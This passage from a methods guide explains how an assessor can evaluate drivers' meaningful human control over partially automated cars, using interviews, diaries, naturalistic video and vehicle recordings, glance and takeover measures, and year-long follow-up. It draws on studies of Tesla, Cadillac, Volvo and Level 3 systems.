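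If the assessor writes the questions with the conditions in mind, she won't have to search transcripts for words that happen to fit. She should ask about particular occasions, since people can recall a moment more reliably than they can average a year. For the commuter, the questions might be:

| Requirement | Question |
|---|---|
| The car acts as people expect | Think of the last van you passed. How much room did the car leave, and how much should it have left? |
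| She understands the car | If the van's door had been open, what would the car have done? |
| She is able to intervene | When did you last notice a problem later than you would have liked? What were you doing just before? |
| She has the authority to intervene | Has the car ever resisted or undone something you did? |
| Someone is responsible | If the car had hit the door, who should have answered for it, and what could they have done differently? |

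The second question has a correct answer, which the assessor should find out before the interview. The last question is about what the responsible person could have done, because people can easily say "it's my responsibility" even if they could have done nothing.

It also helps to ask users for both a positive and a negative experience of each topic, as George and colleagues did in their simulator study. Drivers then have to recall experiences that go against their overall opinion, such as a problem with a car they like. The drivers in that study had only minutes of experience, so people who use automation every day should have more to report.

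### Asking while the memory is fresh

Even a well-written question gets less reliable answers if the drive was three weeks ago. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) shortened the delay between the event and the question to moments. They lent Porsche employees a car for a week of commuting. The car controlled its own speed, slowing for curves and following the vehicle in front, while the driver steered. Whenever drivers took over, they handed control back and then used a phone mounted in the car to record a spoken account of what they had done, in what situation, why, and what they had wanted instead.

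After excluding nine of the 26 drivers, for reasons such as poor notes and faulty data loggers, the researchers had 165 drives and 3,335 labelled interventions, or about one every 1.7 minutes. They matched each note to the vehicle's data. In one example, the car slowed for a bend and the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver explained in the note that they wanted to go faster, a reason the data alone would not have shown.

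With each driver weighted equally, about 54% of interventions came from personal preference. Another 28% were for traffic the system was not designed to handle, such as red lights, and 12% corrected wrong information from the map or sensors. Counting every intervention as a rescue would therefore greatly overstate how often drivers had to rescue this car.

The notes also show why the driver's reasons can't be the only ones that count. The most common preference was for a different speed on straight roads, and in about 85% of those cases the driver wanted to exceed the legal limit. All 17 drivers agreed they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less. A car that learned to speed for them would track their reasons better, but at the expense of tracking the legislature's reasons.

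The study is an imperfect model for the commuter. Her car also steers, so she has less to keep her engaged. Schwager and colleagues chose people who already knew the system and asked them to use it as much as they could. Having to explain every intervention may also change how often drivers intervene. Most importantly, the study has no notes on occasions when a driver was uneasy but did nothing, as happened beside the vans.

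The assessor can fill that gap by choosing a few passes at random each day, including uneventful ones, and asking about them once the car is parked. The commuter might get a message at nine: "At 8:41 you passed two vans. Did you want the car to do anything differently?" Three such questions take a minute and don't distract her from watching the road.

Assessors can also ask about a fixed stretch of road. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), drivers trying a Mercedes-Benz with Level 3 automation evaluated it only on a four-kilometre section of German motorway, during morning and afternoon periods with varying traffic. Their answers are easier to compare because they all judged the car on the same road. But they were using the system for the first time, so their answers are weak evidence about habits. An assessor could ask regular users about one street they all drive.

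### Diaries, repeat interviews and replayed drives

A diary covers more of a person's life than a prompt about one pass. In *DriveStats* (2024), thirty-six American drivers tried a phone app about their driving for ten days. They had to submit an entry at least every two days, with a screenshot and a short video of themselves explaining what had made them look at the app. They received $200 for completing the study. The drivers were not testing automation, but the format would suit the commuter, who could record when she switched the automation on, when she left it off and why.

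People tend to write in a diary when something has happened. Assessors also need to know about uneventful days, so they should ask for entries on fixed days and accept "nothing to report" as a complete answer. Otherwise, two frightening moments will make the whole month look frightening.

Repeat interviews also help because users may not remember how their behaviour has changed. The Tesla questionnaire asked drivers whether their trust, sense of safety and use of Autopilot had changed over time, when they had been using it for more than two years on average. Someone who now drives with her hands in her lap may not remember how tightly she held the wheel in the first week. Asking her the same questions in the first week and again after three months is more reliable, because the assessor can compare her answers.

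In a replay interview, the driver watches a recording of her own drive and talks through it. The assessor should first ask what she remembers, because the recording will change her memory. He then plays the approach to the vans, stops before the car reaches them, and asks what she was paying attention to and what she expected the car to do. He shows the rest only after she answers, because if she sees the outcome first, she may explain it instead of recalling her thoughts.

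Her account is still a self-report, and she may mistake thoughts she is having now for thoughts she had at the time. But the assessor can catch some errors by comparing her account with the recording. For example, she may say she was watching the van's door when the camera shows her looking at the screen.

### Finding the people who gave up

Suryana and colleagues interviewed active users, so anyone who had permanently stopped using the systems was unlikely to be in the sample. The questionnaire included a question about whether drivers had ever stopped using them for long periods, and one driver told Nordhoff and colleagues that he took breaks from FSD Beta because it added stress.

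Surveying only people who still use a system can distort the results considerably. Suppose 100 people buy a car with partial automation and 30 soon stop using the automation because it frightens them. Of the 70 who continue, 63 say they feel safe. A survey of current users would show that 90% feel safe, but the figure for everyone who tried the automation is 63%.

Former users may also have noticed faults that current users have got used to. The assessor can look for owners who have cancelled a subscription, people who have sold the car, and drivers whose logs show that they haven't switched the automation on for months. She should ask what happened on the last drive before they stopped using it. Some will have stopped because of the price or a change of job, so she can't assume that they all lost confidence in the car.

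## Recording ordinary use

An assessor can learn from interviews what a commuter wanted her car to do and how she remembers the drive, but needs a recording to find out where she was looking at 8:41, when the car passed the vans. In a naturalistic study, researchers collect such recordings by putting cameras and data loggers in cars that people use for their ordinary journeys. The researchers don't ride along or give the drivers tasks.

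### How the MIT study works

The Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a useful model because *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes its equipment and procedures in detail. Some participants drive their own cars for more than a year with the researchers' equipment installed, which shows their settled habits. Others borrow an MIT car for about a month and commute in it, which shows how people get to know an unfamiliar system. The borrowers first receive training, partly on the road, so they may understand the car better than many buyers do.

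Three or more cameras film the driver's face, the driver's body and hands, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument display. A logger in the boot stores the car's position and acceleration, as well as the messages between the car's electronic parts, which show the speed, the steering, the use of the pedals and whether the automation is on. Every reading gets a time stamp from the same clock, so researchers can match a glance to a movement of the wheel. The researchers disabled the logger's ability to send messages to the car so that it cannot interfere with the driving.

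None of these cameras points at the kerb, so the assessor would have to add a distance sensor on that side to tell whether the commuter's car left forty centimetres or a metre of space. Equipment designed to study drivers records little about the people outside the car, whose reasons also matter for the tracking condition.

After 37 months, the MIT study had recorded 122 drivers in 29 vehicles, 23 of them Teslas, over 511,638 miles. It had collected 7.1 billion frames of video, including 2.2 billion of drivers' faces. At 30 frames per second, the face video lasts more than 20,000 hours, and watching it once would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Fridman and colleagues therefore use software to estimate where drivers look and how they sit, and human coders label part of the video to train that software.

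Earlier naturalistic studies mostly examined the seconds around crashes and near-crashes. Fridman and colleagues wanted to analyse whole trips instead, but several studies that use the MIT data still rely on people to code short clips around a warning or a takeover. An assessor who uses this method should add clips chosen at random, because clips around these events show very little about the rest of the trip.

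An academic and industry consortium has run the research since 2015, according to MIT's *Building an understanding of how drivers interact with emerging vehicle technologies* (2024). In one of its latest papers, which Wu (2026) summarises in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*, Bridge Zhao and Pnina Gershon try to predict when drivers will hand control to the automation or take it back. They found changes in the driver's behaviour, the car's motion and the surroundings several seconds before control switched, so a clip that begins when the driver touches the wheel would miss them.

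### What to calculate

The table turns recordings into measures and links each one to a requirement of meaningful human control.

| Measure | Calculation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking away | Seconds looking away from the road ÷ seconds in which the eyes are visible | Ability to intervene in time |
| Long glances | Glances away lasting over 2 seconds ÷ all glances away | Ability to intervene in time |
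| Hands on the wheel | Share of time with no hands, one hand and two hands on it | Ability to intervene in time |
| Other activities | Share of time spent on the phone, eating, reading and so on | Ability to intervene in time |
| Use outside the operational design domain | Automated distance outside it ÷ all automated distance | The system stays within its intended conditions |
| Takeovers by cause | Takeovers for each cause per 1,000 automated kilometres | The system acts as people expect |
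| Delay in yielding | Time from the driver's input until the automation gives up control | Authority to intervene |
| Response to warnings | Time from the warning to the correct response, and share with no response | Understanding and ability |

None of these measures shows whether anyone accepts responsibility for what the car does.

### Where drivers look

A glance lasts from the moment the eyes start moving towards something until they start moving away from it. The assessor needs both the total time spent looking away and the length of each glance. Suppose one driver looks away three times in a minute, for five seconds each time. Another spends the minute alternating between looking away for a second and a half and looking back for half a second. The second driver looks away for 75% of the minute, compared with 25% for the first, but only the first would exceed a two-second limit on single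 glances.

The Ford driver in the San Antonio crash behaved more like the second. The NTSB concluded that driver monitoring systems need to evaluate glances over a longer period because short glances add up. An assessor can do this by calculating, for each moment, how much of the previous thirty seconds the driver spent looking away.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on highways with nothing urgent happening. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than after switching it off. With it on, they made fewer glances related to driving and looked mostly down or at the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. Their glances at the road were about the same length with Autopilot on or off,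 so they did not make up for looking away by watching the road longer afterwards.

Part of this difference may come from the timing of the comparison rather than from Autopilot's effect on attention. Drivers who have just taken control have a good reason to look ahead, and they may have taken control because an exit or heavier traffic was coming up.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* used recordings of 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic to examine what happens when drivers switch Autopilot on. Immediately afterwards, glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Such a quick change suggests more than a gradual loss of concentration. Drivers may have switched Autopilot on because they wanted to do something else.

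An assessor also has to decide what counts as looking away. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer) put mirrors in a separate category, while *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) counted mirrors and side windows as part of the road. A driver who checks her mirrors often would look less attentive under a rule that counts only the view ahead as the road. Because checking mirrors is part of supervising the car, it is safer to calculate the figure both with and without mirror checks counted as looking away.

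### Hands, phones and passengers

Gershon and colleagues studied Super Cruise, a Cadillac system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. Fourteen people each borrowed a 2018 car for a month. They drove 5,514 miles with the system on, and it disengaged and prompted them to take over 265 times. In the ten seconds before the 187 events that coders could use, drivers had no hands on the wheel 78% of the time.

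Drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.4 seconds on average to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. At 70 mph, a car travels about 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. The difference supports using hand position as evidence of a driver's ability to take back control. But drivers chose when to let go, and if they did so mainly on straight, empty stretches, they may also have been slower because they saw less need to hurry.

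The researchers recorded these drives between April 2018 and May 2019. Super Cruise monitored the direction of the driver's head, whereas Ford says that BlueCruise now checks both gaze and head position and can detect a blocked camera. An assessor should therefore not assume that the Cadillac figures apply to a current car. However, the NTSB's findings about the two fatal crashes show that a camera can still miss distraction.

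The evidence on other activities is mixed. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent ten cars from five makers to 120 drivers for four weeks each. They found no increase in non-driving tasks, or in time with eyes off the road, when the automation was steering and controlling the speed, which conflicts with the Autopilot results. But *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial in which drivers were more distracted with a Volvo system than in manual driving during the later part of the trial. An average over the whole month could hide a late increase like this.

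Clip length also affects how common an activity appears. Russell and colleagues recorded whether any task occurred during a 15-second clip, while an earlier project had used six-second clips. Suppose a driver handles her phone for five seconds once a minute, which is 8% of her time. If clips were placed at random, 18% of six-second clips would include some phone use, compared with 33% of 15-second clips. Assessors can compare these percentages only if the clips are the same length. Measuring the share of time spent on each activity avoids the problem.

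The categories used to record behavior can also obscure whether a driver is supervising the car. In Russell and colleagues' study, the most common "non-driving" tasks were interacting with a passenger and monitoring the instrument panel, but monitoring the panel may be part of supervising the car. Mueller and colleagues had the opposite problem with a Tesla Model 3, which shows its speed, maps and entertainment on one screen. They could not tell why drivers were looking at the screen, so they counted every look as related to driving, even if the driver was choosing music.

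### When the automation is on in the wrong place

To find use outside the operational design domain, the assessor matches the car's position to a road map and adds data on speed, weather and any roadworks. She should take the intended conditions from the owner's manual, since the software may allow more than the manual recommends. Russell and colleagues note that a system intended only for highways may work anywhere with lane markings, and that could include the commuter's street.

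In most of the driving examined, people used the automation roughly as its makers intended. They switched it on less in heavy traffic, in rain and away from major highways. If a driver like that has the automation on for a low percentage of her driving, the figure partly reflects her judgement. For a system that works only on mapped roads, a low percentage mostly reflects which roads are mapped, so the assessor should concentrate on conditions that can change before the map is updated, such as temporary roadworks.

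### Why drivers take over

Logs record when the automation switched off, but rarely why. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and vehicle data for the ten seconds before and after each one. Software flagged turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs, and reviewers checked the video and signals. Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver went on following the lane or the car ahead. A raw count would have included thousands of cases in which the driver only wanted to turn or had reached a red light.

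An assessor could sort the remaining takeovers much as Schwager and colleagues did, into errors, situations outside the system's abilities and drivers' preferences. If a van crew's agreed expectation was a metre of room, the reviewer should record a takeover to give the van more room as an error in tracking, even though it would seem to be a preference if the reviewer considered only the driver. Reviewers should use the list of expectations that the assessor wrote beforehand, and a separate code when the video does not show the reason for a takeover.

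Wang and Zhou also show why the moment of takeover needs a definition. Among takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases, though typically by only 0.08 seconds. This delay depends partly on the car's criteria for switching off the automation, so it is useful for judging authority. If the automation usually switches off within a tenth of a second but sometimes takes a full second, the assessor should examine the slow cases.

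Danger can increase after the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. The median time for the conflict to ease was about two seconds. Assessors should follow the event until the gap stops closing, because a driver who takes over quickly may still respond too weakly. But the 78.5% figure does not show that automation made these situations worse. A driver without automation also gets closer to a slowing car before the brakes take full effect, and the researchers did not compare automated with manual driving.

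Reviewers examined 749 safety-critical cases separately. In 43%, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle suddenly cut in. In 97 cases, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late or did not match the data. Wang and Zhou do not blame a particular sensor or the maker's software. These cases are a good place for an assessor to look for silent failures, which she would miss if she relied on the car's data alone.

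### What a response to a warning proves

To measure how a driver responds to a warning, the assessor records when the warning started, what the driver did and when they looked back at the road. The car's log usually covers only the first two. Mueller and colleagues analysed 3,858 attention reminders from 14 people who each borrowed a 2020 Tesla for a month. The car first prompted drivers to turn the wheel slightly, then added sounds. If a driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

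Drivers nudged the wheel to end 66% of the reminders and used a scroll button on it for another 14%. In 126 cases, they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. All of these actions ended the reminder, but none proves that the driver had started watching the road again.

A reminder does not prove that the driver had let go, either. In 52% of the first-level reminders for which coders could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. The car registered only a turning force, so it could not detect a hand at rest. An assessor with the reminder log but no video could wrongly count about half of these reminders as hands-free driving.

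Assessors also need to find out why a response was slow. Russell and colleagues sampled 449 requests to take the wheel, and in 118 of them the driver had no hands on the wheel. These drivers reacted in 0.94 seconds on average. Some took much longer or did nothing, and the video showed that they were watching the road and deliberately testing the system, often while explaining it to a passenger. They were probably able to respond, so it would be wrong to count these cases as failures of attention, even if the test was a bad idea.

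In the Cadillac study, the takeover request drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 83% of the time in the five seconds before the system gave up control and 68% in the five seconds after, while glances at the instrument display rose from 8% to 27%. Gershon and colleagues think that drivers were looking for the reason or checking whether the system was still on. If so, the design is partly at fault, because drivers had to look for an explanation when they needed to steer. The assessor can test this by asking drivers after they park what they thought had happened.

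### Comparing similar roads

Drivers tend to use automation where driving is easy, and they may also feel free to look away there. Comparing all automated driving with all manual driving would then attribute looking away to the automation when the easy road caused it. In this invented example, drivers spend 100 hours driving with automation and 100 without it.

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
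| Hours on motorways | 80 | 20 |
| Time looking away on motorways | 20% | 18% |
| Hours on city streets | 20 | 80 |
| Time looking away on city streets | 8% | 6% |
| Time looking away overall | 17.6% | 8.4% |

Overall, drivers look away more than twice as much with the automation on. On either type of road, the difference is only two percentage points. To combine the road types fairly, the assessor gives both kinds of driving the same mix:

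matched difference = sum over road types of [share of automated hours × (automated % − manual %)].

Here that is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2 percentage points. She should also match by speed, traffic, weather and time of day, and compare each driver with their own manual driving where possible. She should leave out any road that drivers never drive manually, because she has no comparison for it.

*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) separates glances into three speed ranges before comparing driving with and without lane centring. For comparison, Wang and Zhou chose episodes from the same drives, at similar speeds, in which the driver did not take over.

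The bias can also make automation look safer than it is. Russell and colleagues recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and found no statistical relationship between their rate and the use of automation. This result does not show that automated driving was as safe as manual driving on the same roads, because drivers used automation less in rain and heavy traffic, and there were only 71 events.

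Matching cannot correct for what the assessor doesn't record. If the commuter switches the automation on because she wants to answer a message, she will look away more on the same road at the same speed, even if the automation has no effect. The assessor can get a fairer comparison by asking her to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen workday each week, though this makes the study a little less natural.

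### Drivers who know about the camera

Everyone in these studies agreed to be recorded, so they may behave better than usual. Russell and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers appeared to adapt to cameras in less than an hour. The Tesla recordings give this some support, since one driver ignored warnings for so long that the car disabled Autopilot on 12 separate trips. But the recordings can't show how much worse drivers would have behaved without a camera.

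The choice of participants may matter as much. For the Cadillac study, Gershon and colleagues turned away people with a police-reported crash or at least two traffic convictions in the past year. This is understandable when lending someone a car, but it excludes drivers an assessor would particularly like to observe. The assessor can instead recruit owners with varied driving records and install cameras in their own cars. If the cars already log warnings, she can compare the number per 1,000 kilometres before and after the cameras are installed. A sharp fall would suggest that drivers are changing their behaviour because they are being filmed.

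### When coders disagree or cannot see

Two coders can agree on nearly every frame of a video and still disagree on the final measure. For example, in a ten-second clip of 300 frames, one coder might record a glance away as lasting 57 frames (1.9 seconds) and the other as lasting 63 frames (2.1 seconds). They agree on 98% of frames, but if the measure is the number of glances longer than two seconds, only the second coder would count this one. The assessor should therefore check agreement on the final measure as well as on individual frames.

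Mueller and colleagues had a second person review 30% of the coded clips and a lead coder review another 10%. That will catch mistakes, but reviewers who can see the first person's labels may tend to accept them. It is better to have two people code a random sample without seeing each other's work, report how often they agree, and write a rule for the cases they disagreed on. Software that codes video needs the same test, with extra clips from dark roads and of drivers who wear glasses.

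Darkness or sunglasses sometimes hide the driver's eyes. In the Tesla study, glance data were missing for 32% of the events with only a first-level reminder, 58% of those with stronger warnings and 69% of those in which the car disabled Autopilot. Mueller and colleagues report that including incomplete events did not substantially change the patterns, but they had glance data for only five of the 16 most serious events.

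An infrared camera would help at night. For events that still can't be coded, the assessor can calculate the result twice, first assuming that drivers were watching the road and then that they weren't. If the car passes under only one of these assumptions, the recordings are inconclusive.

### Getting hold of the makers' data

Carmakers can record far more driving than any university. The multitasking paper used data that more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars sent wirelessly over a year, including eye tracking and touchscreen use. Employees drove some of these cars to work and in their free time. According to company figures reported by Kelley Blue Book (2026), Ford added half a million cars with BlueCruise in 2025, and hands-free miles rose by 88%. These figures show how widely people use the system, but an assessor would also need to know how often drivers looked away and how they responded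 to warnings.

Automakers do not have to supply this information in a standard form. The NTSB found that the United States has no federal requirement to record data on partial automation. As a result, important information about the two Ford crashes remained inconsistent and inaccessible to investigators, regulators and even automakers.

Wang and Zhou collected recordings without relying on the carmakers. They used openpilot, driver assistance software from comma.ai that can also record while the car's own system is driving. About two-thirds of their clips came from factory systems, in cars of many makes. But the clips show only the road, not the driver, and the recordings don't show which vehicle the factory software was following. Many drives came from openpilot's community, whose members are probably keener on automation than most commuters. An assessor could combine a similar logger with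 a camera facing the driver.

If a maker agrees to cooperate, the assessor should send it the exact calculation she wants, broken down by road type, speed and software version, because an overall average could hide the differences that matter. The version matters because makers can change a car remotely. Mueller and colleagues list 12 versions of Tesla's software in use during their study. The assessor should also ask for a random sample of trips to check against her own recordings, and agree beforehand that the maker cannot block publication. If the maker refuses, she should say so in her verdict. Drivers may also be able to help. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can pass on to the assessor.

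### Protecting the people in the recording

A month of video records whom the commuter travels with and what she says on the phone, and the position data show where she lives. The MIT study requires all drivers to sign a consent form approved by an ethics board. Labels on the windows warn passengers about the recording. The consortium's full members, who can include carmakers and insurers, may also use the data for their own purposes. A driver should know this before she agrees, since an insurer might be interested in how often she looks at her phone.

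The van crew and the cyclist also appear in the recording, and they have not signed anything. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, footage that identifies them can be personal data as well. An assessor needs legal advice for the country where she works, but some precautions make sense anywhere:

- record sound only if the study needs it;
- remove the start and end of each trip from the position data;
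- blur faces and number plates outside the car; and
- let software turn the driver's video into glance labels inside the car, so that most of the video never leaves it.

These precautions can weaken the evidence. If the software deletes the video immediately, nobody can check its labels, so the assessor should keep a small random sample under restricted access until she has published her verdict. Participants should also be able to delete a trip. Some will delete the trips where they behaved worst, so she should report the number of deletions with her results.

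## Following users over months

A month of recordings may show that a commuter watches the road closely as her car passes the vans. By the following spring, she will have passed them perhaps two hundred times without incident, and her car may be running different software. An assessment based on the first month may no longer be accurate for her or the car.

People change how they act as they grow used to a system, which researchers call *behavioural adaptation*. This can help, because new users of an automated car learn what it does badly. But they can also become slower to intervene while feeling just as much in control.

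### What each change would look like

| What changes | What the data would show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust grows | Higher ratings, more use on suitable roads, fewer precautionary takeovers | Wary drivers have left the study |
| Attention falls | More time looking away with the automation on, and no similar rise in manual driving on the same roads | Drivers now switch it on when they want to do something else |
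| Manual skill fades | Less steady steering and later braking on a fixed stretch driven by hand | Winter weather or worn tyres |
| The software changes | A sudden jump when a new version arrives, only in the cars that received it | A holiday or a new route in the same week |

Trust and attention need separate measures. A driver may trust her car more because she has learned where it works well, and still watch the road as closely as before.

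### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT ran one of the first trials to follow new users over time. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. With cruise control alone, they did so about as often as in manual driving, or less often.

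The published figures need to be read carefully. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) carries a correction, because the researchers found errors in the video coding and recoded all the Volvo footage. The correction says drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same group, suggests that this figure comes from a different comparison. It reports that the odds of driving with both hands off in the last two weeks were 17.4 times higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, and 9.6 times higher than with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

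Drivers rarely had both hands off the wheel, although either ratio sounds alarming. They did so for 0.5% of their time with Pilot Assist in the first half of the trial and 6.2% in the second. Together, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in the second half of the highway driving analysed, so 6.2% was less than four minutes. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the behaviour increased, but poor evidence of how much.

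### Two more groups

*Rinse and repeat*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper on three samples of drivers, added 19 people to the original ten. The table shows the share of highway driving time people spent on activities such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The last column subtracts the change in manual driving, since people may also relax in a borrowed car when the automation is off.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Extra change with Pilot Assist |
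|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | +8.4 points |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | +20.5 points |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | −1.6 points |

Groups A and B began the month less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it and ended more distracted. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. An assessor who looked only for change over the month would find almost nothing wrong with group C, although its drivers were about twice as distracted with Pilot Assist as when driving manually.

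Group B's large increase is weak evidence because its ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in total in the second half. The 24.7% is therefore roughly nine minutes, and one or two drivers could account for much of it. Group C's figure for the same period is based on nearly eight hours.

Adaptation may also depend on the road. McDonnell and colleagues, as described by Reagan and colleagues, tested drivers before and after six weeks of using partial automation. Drivers' mental workload with the automation on fell over that time, but only on a simple stretch of interstate. After the six weeks, workload was higher with automation than without it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone steadily relaxes.

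### Fewer alarms without more attention

The month-long Tesla study by Mueller and colleagues shows how a safety record can improve while drivers become less engaged. The 14 drivers had never used partial automation before and drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on.

| Estimated rate per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first level | 262 | 331 | +26% |
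| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel in the seconds around first-level reminders rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on non-driving activities rose by 9. Drivers whose hands were off took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both weeks, but in week four they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. A manufacturer could nonetheless present the second row as proof that drivers had become more attentive.

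The 26% rise in reminders probably understates the change. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in week one, but only 43% in week four. Applying the remaining shares to the reminder rates gives about 52 reminders per 1,000 miles with both hands off in week one and 189 in week four, more than three times as many. These estimates are rough because coders could not always see the driver's hands.

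The evidence on gaze is less clear. Looks down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points while looks at the car's screen fell by 8, so the time spent looking at the road can't have changed much. Coders couldn't tell why drivers looked at the screen, so drivers may have been supervising the car less or just replacing one distraction with another.

The drivers had learned to avoid serious warnings, but there is no sign that they had become more attentive. The researchers examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it is unknown whether attention fell over whole trips. Frequent short lapses may still be safer than long ones. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) notes that the odds of a crash grow with the length of a lapse, but that lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value.

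### Repeated use of more automated cars

At Level 3, drivers may stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over, so spending more time on other activities is not misuse. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, 30 people used a simulated Level 3 car over six sessions, switching the automation on and off as they liked. Their trust, feeling of safety and time spent on other activities rose between the first and fourth sessions. Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) reported similar changes among 61 drivers of simulated Level 3 and Level 4 cars, who also looked away from the road more.

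Wörle and Metz report in *Misuse or abuse of automation?* that half the participants in a simulator study of adaptation to Level 3 automated driving slept during it, and that sleep impaired their takeovers. A questionnaire about trust would not have revealed this. Woerle (2021) lists measures that could reveal it in simulator research, including recordings of brain activity to detect sleep and standardised ratings of takeovers from video.

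People may be readier to sleep in a simulator than on a road. L3Pilot's *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* also covers repeated use on real roads, including a study in which a hidden second driver controlled the car. Zerbe (2021) explains in *Long-Term User Acceptance and Trust in Automated Vehicles* that this car appeared to drive itself on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The method exposes people to real traffic before a finished system exists, but they adapt to a skilled human driver, who may make different mistakes from a machine.

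### Does manual skill fade?

The Volvo and Tesla studies don't show whether drivers lose manual skill. Reagan and colleagues recorded manual driving in every group, but they measured distraction and hand position, not how well people steered or braked. Research on manual driving just after a period of automation doesn't answer the question either, because a driver may be clumsy for a minute after taking over and then recover. A loss of skill would still be present after several days without automation.

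The assessor can test for loss of driving skill by asking the commuter to manually drive the same short stretch of road near her home at each stage of the study, after a day or two with the automation off. The assessor then compares her steering, lane position and braking with those from her earlier drives. The log should also show how far she drives by hand each month, since a driver who still does half her driving herself is less likely to lose the skill.

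The assessor needs a simulator or a test track to find out whether the commuter can still swerve round an opening door, because an easy stretch won't show this. *Steering through Time* (2026) proposes combining phone sensing and daily questionnaires with a simulator test of takeovers, so that researchers know something about drivers' ordinary state before testing them. An assessor could repeat that combination at the start and end of the year, using different hazards so that the commuter doesn't just learn the test.

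### A year with the commuter

*Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* divides adaptation into five phases: a first encounter lasting a day, three to four weeks of learning, a trust phase up to six months, adjustment up to a year, and readjustment in the second year. If these timings are roughly right, a four-week trial ends at about the time drivers finish learning. Mueller and colleagues say they do not know whether their drivers' behaviour had settled by week four.

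A workable study of the commuter and other new owners could follow this schedule:

| When | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Four weeks before the automation is available | Manual driving on the usual roads, and the fixed stretch |
| First week | Every drive, and the driver's predictions of what the car will do |
| One, three, six and twelve months | Two weeks of driving each time, with the same questions and the fixed stretch |
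| When someone stops using the automation | The last automated drives and the reason for stopping, followed by the remaining measurements |

The baseline has to come first because some people adapt almost immediately, as group C may have done. The questions should cover responsibility as well as trust, because George and colleagues suspect that people's sense of responsibility may change as they gain experience of automation they feel they can trust. Their simulator sessions were too short to test this. The assessor should also record frightening events, since one unexpected swerve may affect a driver more than a month of uneventful commuting.

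The study also needs a comparison group, ideally owners of the same model whom the assessor has chosen at random to wait a year for the automation. Their driving shows what would have changed anyway:

effect = (change since baseline with automation) − (change since baseline without it).

If drivers with automation go from looking away 12% of the time to 20%, and the waiting group goes from 12% to 15%, the estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. Owners may refuse to wait a year for automation they have paid for. Drivers of similar cars without automation are the next best comparison group, although people who buy automation may differ from those who don't.

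### A separate line for each driver

Like the model in the Delft simulator study, the Tesla study's statistical models gave each driver a separate starting point, but not a separate slope, meaning a separate rate of change. A model with both has this form:

time looking away = driver's own starting point + (driver's own monthly change × months) + effects of road and software version + noise.

In this invented example, twenty drivers all start out looking away 15% of the time.

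| | First week | Month six | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 drivers | 15% | 10% | −0.83 points |
| 2 drivers | 15% | 60% | +7.5 points |
| Average of all 20 | 15% | 15% | 0 |

A model with one common slope would show no change. Yet two drivers now look away most of the time, and if everyone drives equally far, those two account for 40% of all the looking away in the group. With a separate slope for each driver, the average is still zero, but the slopes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points a month, which shows that drivers are changing in different directions.

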